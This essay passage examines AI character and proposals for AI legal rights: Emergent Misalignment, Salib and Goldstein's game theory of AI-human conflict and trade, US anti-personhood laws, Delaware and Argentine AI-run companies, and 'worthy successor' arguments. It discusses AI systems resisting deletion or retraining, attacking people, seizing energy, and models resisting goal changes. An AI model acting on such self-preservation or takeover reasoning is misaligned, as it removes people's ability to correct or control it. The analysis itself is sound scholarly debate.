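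*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) makes that worry more concrete. It describes a version of GPT-4o trained on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The model then gave alarming answers to some questions unrelated to code, for example that AI should enslave people. This hardly happened when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a class. The code was the same in both cases, so the model seems to have learned something about the sort of assistant that would deceive a user. If so, training a language model to do whatever it is told might also teach it the character of a person who obeys any order, and people have good reasons to fear such a person.

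Bengio and colleagues would answer that this happens because language models learn by imitating people. They want to train Scientist AI from scratch, on records of who said what, so that it has no character to corrupt. These positions are compatible, because a machine that has learned to write like a person probably needs a good character, while one that only estimates probabilities may not. Only the first kind exists at a useful scale, so developers have a practical reason to work on character now, even if LawZero later proves it unnecessary.

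### Neither tool nor colleague

*Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, *Science*, 2025) argues that the whole debate wrongly treats large models as intelligent agents, and that people should compare them with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. All of these let people use what many others know. The price of wheat summarises the plans of thousands of farmers and bakers, and a model summarises a vast amount of human writing. Each summary also leaves things out, and whoever controls it gains power over the people who rely on it.

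This fits what AI-written summaries have done to publishers on the web. It also explains how a system with no goals can do harm, as the stock market did in 2010. The comparison fits coding agents less well, because they can edit files for hours to carry out a request, which a price can't do. Farrell and colleagues were writing about models, and developers have since built a great deal around them. Still, a bureaucracy also acts, through officials who follow rules and instructions.

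People have controlled bureaucracies through elections, audits, published rules and rights of appeal, and seldom by making sure that every official was on their side. Someone refused welfare can ask another official to review the decision without having to prove that the first one had bad intentions. European data protection law already gives people a similar right to human intervention in many decisions that a computer makes alone, such as an automatic refusal of credit. This right is useful only if the reviewer has the time and knowledge to reach a different decision.

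## Legal rights for AI systems: the proposal to make machines partners

Only people have the rights that let them challenge an official or a computer. Some lawyers and philosophers want to give AI systems legal rights too, so that machines with their own aims would gain more by making deals with people than by fighting them. Such a machine would work for itself, unlike a personal agent, but it would be an ally because it shared an interest with people, just as a driver avoids a crash because he is in the car too.

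Saffo also expected AI systems to get legal standing, but because people would sympathize with them. He thought people would "attribute feelings and rights to AIs" long before the machines could demand rights. He wrote that people in Descartes's time considered a crying dog no different from "a gear whining for want of oil", yet an Argentine court had just granted rights to an orangutan.

### Sandra the orangutan

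Sandra, an orangutan, lived alone in the Buenos Aires zoo. An animal-rights group petitioned for habeas corpus, a procedure that makes a court examine whether someone's detention is lawful. In December 2014 a federal court wrote in a very short ruling that animals are "non-human subjects" with rights, but it did not free Sandra, and the case went on to the city's courts. In October 2015 a city judge, Elena Liberatori, called her a non-human person and ordered better living conditions. The zoo closed the next year, and in 2019 Sandra moved to a sanctuary in Florida.

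Courts elsewhere have disagreed about such cases. In 2016 a judge in Mendoza, Argentina, ordered that a chimpanzee be moved to a sanctuary, but in 2022 New York's highest court refused to treat an elephant named Happy as a person.

Sandra's rights protected her from bad treatment. She still couldn't own anything or sign a contract, and people had to bring the case for her. Sympathy tends to produce rights of this kind, and they are probably the wrong kind for making powerful machines safe.

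### Why both sides would attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), first circulated in 2024, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems legal rights to make people safer. They consider systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can plan around what people will do, and could do great harm but might lose a war. They leave out weaker systems because those are no threat, and systems strong enough to win without losses because rights would make no difference to them. The argument doesn't depend on whether any of these systems are conscious.

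Under present law, an AI system is the property of the company that made it. If its goals match the company's by 40 per cent and a replacement's would match by 80 per cent, the company has good reason to delete or retrain it. A system that foresaw this would have reason to resist, and governments would take the company's side. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a game. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff and the second is people's.

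| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same reasoning applies to people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

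A peace treaty would not help, because once one side had destroyed the other, no court would be left to enforce it. Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help either, since it already expects people to switch it off. Salib and Goldstein concede that the real situation might be a different game from this one, which they chose partly because it is the hardest to escape.

### Protection without trade

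Suppose the law gave AI systems rights like Sandra's, so that a company could make a system work but not delete it. In the article's example, an obedient AI would then get 1,500, more than the 1,000 it would get from a fight. People would get 3,500 by exploiting it, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. That would keep the peace, but only while people kept exploiting the AI. If they became kinder and left it alone, it would gain by attacking.

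The peace also depends on the exact numbers. The AI and people share 5,000 in this example because that is what a one-sided attack is worth. If an attack were worth 3,999, they would share only that much, and no division could give the AI more than 1,000 and also give people more than 3,000. Anything people give the AI under such a scheme comes out of their own share, so the AI also has reason to expect them to take the rights back.

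### 1,667 trades

When humans and AIs trade, both sides gain. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. Each side would be tempted to take what the other had delivered and give nothing back, but a court can remove that temptation by making the side that cheats pay damages.

| | Gains without a court | Gains with a court |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the bargain | 3 each | 3 each |
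| One cheats | 5 for the cheat, 0 for the other | 2 each |
| Both cheat | 1 each | 1 each |

When a court can enforce the bargain, each side does better by keeping it, whatever the other side does. Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AI systems the right to make contracts, which corporations already have. They would also give them two other rights that corporations have, the right to own property and the right to sue anyone who harms them. Without the right to own property, the company could take the computing time.

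An attack can happen only once and gains the attacker 5,000 if it succeeds. Each trade gains each side only 3, but they can keep trading, and after 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001. If both expect to make at least that many trades, neither does better by attacking.

The article does not account for the possibility that trade will end early or that later gains will count for less. A footnote says that allowing for this would generally just mean more rounds, but that is too optimistic. If each trade has a one in 1,000 chance of being the last, the two sides can expect 1,000 trades, worth 3,000 to each, and attacking is better. At one trade a day, peace is the better choice only if each side expects the relationship to last more than four and a half years. The incentive to keep the peace depends on how much trade is still to come, not on past trade, because an attacker could keep what it had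 already earned.

### Fear of the other side

War remains possible even if future trade is worth more than 5,000. A side that expects an attack does better to attack as well, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. If future trade is worth *V* to each side, attacking is the better choice when a side thinks the chance of being attacked is above (*V* − 5,000) / (*V* − 4,000).

| Value of future trade to each side | Chance of being attacked above which attacking is better |
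|---|---|
| 5,100 | 9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 14,000 | 90% |

So trade has to be much better than war, unless each side is confident of the other's intentions.

Salib and Goldstein propose granting the rights early, while AI systems are still too weak to be dangerous. People would be giving up something valuable they could have kept, which should make their peaceful intentions believable. Salib and Goldstein also reassure readers that people would quickly override the rights if AI systems did something terrible. But this reassurance weakens the signal to the machines, whose rights would last only as long as people felt safe.

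### Whose goals, and for how long?

The game assumes that an AI system wants roughly the same things for years. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which models resisted attempts to change their goals, which gives the assumption some support. But companies replace their models every few months, and a system that expects to be replaced within months has little to gain from a long trading relationship. Rights might help a system last longer, since it could use its own money to pay for the computers it runs on. That would help only if its goals were stable by then, and models' goals don't seem stable, since training a model on insecure code can turn it against people.

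It is also unclear who the other party would be. The article treats all the AI systems as one player, reasoning that copies with identical goals would act together, and does not say how the law should tell them apart. If their goals differed, one could start a war the rest did not want. *Against Coercion* (2026), which proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract" between people and machines, describes having many parties as an advantage, because AI systems would also want the law to protect them from one another.

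### Something to sell

Peace through trade lasts only as long as people have something the machines want. Salib and Goldstein accept that machines may eventually do every job better than people, but they rely on comparative advantage to keep trade going. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. It could maintain its own computers, but that would use computing time it would rather spend on primes, so it hires people to do the maintenance.

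Whether it does so depends on what is scarce. Suppose a robot needs one hour of chip time and 2 units of energy for a day's maintenance, while a person needs 10 units of energy, including food and housing, and no chip time. If an hour of chip time is worth 100 units of energy, the robot needs the equivalent of 102 units a day and the person needs 10. If chips become so plentiful that an hour is worth 1 unit, the robot needs the equivalent of 3 units and the person still needs 10.

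In that second case, wages fall below upkeep, as they did for horses, and the danger is greater because the employer also wants the energy that keeps the workers alive. Salib and Goldstein say an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve. They hope a very capable system would build fusion reactors instead, which would make energy plentiful and leave chips as the scarce resource. That could happen, but it is a weak basis for human safety, and people would have little control over it.

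### Courts and copies

A court can make a company pay because it can seize the company's bank account. It could do the same to an AI system if people controlled the bank that held its money and the data centre that housed its computers. A copy of the system running on stolen computers in another country would be much harder to punish.

Salib and Goldstein would require AI systems to keep records of how they use computing power and give regulators copies of their *weights*, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Fines would depend on how much an offence helped a system gain power, even if the offence had not yet harmed anyone. They also think people need some way to ensure that AI systems would lose a lot in a war. An off-switch that worked only some of the time would help, as would a device that crippled production of advanced chips in an emergency.

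They oppose giving AI systems a right to copy themselves, because copies could soon outnumber people many times over. They also oppose a right to self-improvement and broad rights to privacy, and suggest laws barring AI systems from buying weapons or political influence. They argue that AI systems would not need the vote, since foreign companies trade safely in many countries where they cannot vote.

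*Against Coercion* would go further and give each AI system inalienable ownership of its weights and of the computing power it needs to exist. The paper does not say how to count systems that can be copied. This is a serious gap, because if every copy had a right to the computer it ran on, a system could acquire property just by copying itself.

### Who would own the world?

Even without copying, AI systems might come to own most things. If they started with 1 per cent of all wealth, and their wealth grew by 10 per cent a year while people's grew by 3 per cent, they would own half of everything after about 70 years. If theirs grew by 30 per cent a year, it would take about 20 years.

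The comparison with corporations is misleading because an AI system that owned itself would have no shareholders. A corporation can outlive its founders and become enormously rich, but its profits go to shareholders, who are ultimately people.

Salib and Goldstein reply that wealth alone wouldn't make a system attack, because war would still destroy resources and trade would still be profitable. In one of their examples, war destroys 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both should prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that. But if the machines' chance of winning rose to 90 per cent, they could expect 72 per cent from war and people only 8. A peaceful division might then leave people with little more than 8 per cent.

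People could live very well on 8 per cent of a much richer world. They would be safe in the sense that matters to Salib and Goldstein, but they would have lost most of their influence, like the citizens of a generous oil state. Governments could tax the machines to slow this, but a tax high enough to stop it would also remove the machines' reason to trade.

### Rights and the off-switch

Another worry is that rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that human rights conflict all the time, and that courts have decades of practice in balancing them. A person's right to liberty doesn't stop the police from arresting a gunman, but it entitles him to a hearing afterwards.

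The law could allow people to switch an AI system off at once and argue about it later, because a court can order the company to switch it back on. In this respect, the arrangement works better for software than for people. Deleting or retraining a system can't be reversed this way unless the company is required to keep a copy of the original. The proposal also assumes that the off switch works, which is an engineering question.

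### The law in 2026

No country gives AI systems the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose. In 2017 Saudi Arabia announced, as a publicity gesture, that it had made a robot named Sophia a citizen. English law does not recognise AI as a legal person, and the law firm Trowers & Hamlins knew of no proposal before Parliament to change that.

Several American states have passed laws denying AI legal personhood. Idaho acted first, in 2022. Its law, as given in Idaho Pressbooks' *Idaho Legislation*, denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects", which excludes both Saffo's machines and his orangutan. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee's governor signed a similar law, Senate Bill 837, in April 2026, according to AI Law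 Wiki's *News-Tennessee-AI-Bills-Signed-April-2026* (2026). *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* counts bills in twelve states since 2022, of which these four have become law.

Many sponsors put the case in religious terms, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*. Cody Maynard, whose bill passed Oklahoma's House by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, said that AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would", as quoted in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. He also worried about people trying to marry their AI companions, so the sympathy Saffo predicted does exist, and lawmakers are reacting against it.

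Ohio's House Bill 469 became the best known of these proposals. According to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission, it would declare AI systems "nonsentient" for all legal purposes and bar them from being anyone's spouse or a company's officer, director or manager. Signal Ohio reports that they also could not own real estate, and that developers would be responsible for any harm their systems caused. The bill has stalled. In July 2026, the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* still listed only three committee hearings, all from October and November 2025. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the legislature's term ends at the end of December.

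Alexander and Simon (2025) call the bill too broad in *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future*. An objection in The Regulatory Review is that such laws settle the question permanently. That is an exaggeration, since a legislature can repeal its own laws. The declaration about sentience is odd in any case, because a vote can settle legal questions such as who may own a house, but not whether a machine feels anything.

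### Companies run by machines

A few governments are moving the other way, for commercial reasons. In July 2026 Delaware, where many American companies are registered, proposed a new kind of company called an AIC. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) announced the plan in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state, and John Nay runs Norm Ai, the firm leading the project. Their article in Fortune (2026) says an AI agent would manage the company from day to day. At the agent's direction, the AIC could sue, hold property and take on debts. Its only member, a person or another company, would have to keep it adequately funded. Delaware plans to test AICs under supervision first.

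On paper, an AIC has all three of the rights in Salib and Goldstein's package. But if its member also owns it, as the member of an ordinary limited liability company does, the agent neither gains from a good bargain nor loses from a fine. Roman law had a similar arrangement, which was convenient for business but gave slaves no rights. A master could let a slave trade with a fund called the *peculium*, and creditors could sue the master, usually only up to the value of the fund.

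Argentina's proposal is bolder. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) describes a government bill for a "non-human corporation", which AI agents could own and run without any shareholders, although a person would still be liable for its debts. It is part of a plan to replace the country's 1972 company law. Muñoz's *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (2026) lists objections about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. Senators revived the committee debate on 11 August, according to Ybarra's *Senado* (2026). Later that month, the government decided to change the part about automated companies because of the criticism, El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported.

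### Who answers for the harm?

On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He also said people must oversee decisions about life, freedom and the use of force.

If AI systems can be sued in their own right, firms could use them to avoid liability. Suppose a firm hands its delivery drones to an AI system that owns itself and has $10,000. If a drone then causes injuries worth $1 million, the victims can win in court and still collect only 1 per cent of what they are owed.

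This is a strong objection to rights that replace human liability, but a law can grant rights to machines and still hold humans liable. Employees have rights, and employers still have to pay for many of the injuries their employees cause at work. Delaware's funding requirement and Argentina's provision for a liable human serve a similar purpose. Salib and Goldstein would answer that rules designed to hold people accountable will fail once machines operate without human oversight. If a system had traded independently for forty years, it would indeed be hard to say which person should answer for its decisions. The Pope could fairly reply that this is a reason not to let a system trade that way.

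### An ally without rights

Dogs are already allies of people, though they own nothing and sign no contracts. Nicholas Humphrey compared machines with dogs in his 2015 answer on Edge, in reply to the fear that machines might come to understand people too well, as psychopaths are sometimes said to do. He wrote that the result with dogs has been mutual benefit, "not a competition". He accepted that people would have to watch for machines becoming manipulative, as they do with dogs, but saw no reason to doubt that people would stay in control.

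The law protects dogs from cruelty and holds owners responsible for bites, which is close to what the Pope wants for machines. This arrangement works partly because a dog can't win a war against people. In Salib and Goldstein's terms, a dog is a weak system, which is safe with or without rights. Dogs also take months to breed and can't redesign themselves, so people have had thousands of years to correct their own mistakes. The comparison is reassuring about machines that stay weak, but we can learn little from it about the ones that worry Salib and Goldstein.

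In *Will Thinking Machines Evolve To Be As Wonderful As Dogs?*, another answer in the same collection, Nesse (2015) raises a different difficulty. He wrote that human desires shape these machines and that people understand their own desires poorly. He compared internet content to processed food. People who choose whatever pleases them may therefore end up with machines that flatter them instead of good companions. They have made similar mistakes with dogs, breeding some for flat faces that make it hard to breathe.

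### A worthy successor

Rees expected machines to outlast human thought, and some people would welcome that. The roboticist Hans Moravec described future robots as humanity's descendants in *Mind Children* (1988). The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed them rather than resist it. Daniel Faggella, who writes about the future of AI, uses the term *worthy successor* for a machine so capable and morally valuable that people should gladly let it determine the future.

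The argument starts from the idea that knowledge, happiness and creativity are valuable whoever has them. If machines could have far more of all three, a future that belonged to them would be better than one that belonged to people, and insisting on human control would be mere prejudice in favour of our own species. Part of the argument is an analogy with parents, who hope their children will surpass them.

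The philosopher Bernard Williams answered a similar argument in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He imagined benevolent, superior aliens who conclude that the world would be better without people. He thought anyone who considered joining them would have misunderstood what ethics is for. People can care about human beings in particular without believing that humans are the most important beings in the universe, much as parents can love their own child without thinking it the best child in the world.

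The comparison with children also overlooks that parents would have died anyway, while a machine successor might displace people who could have gone on living. And nobody yet knows how to tell whether a machine is conscious, so people might give up their future to something that could not enjoy it.
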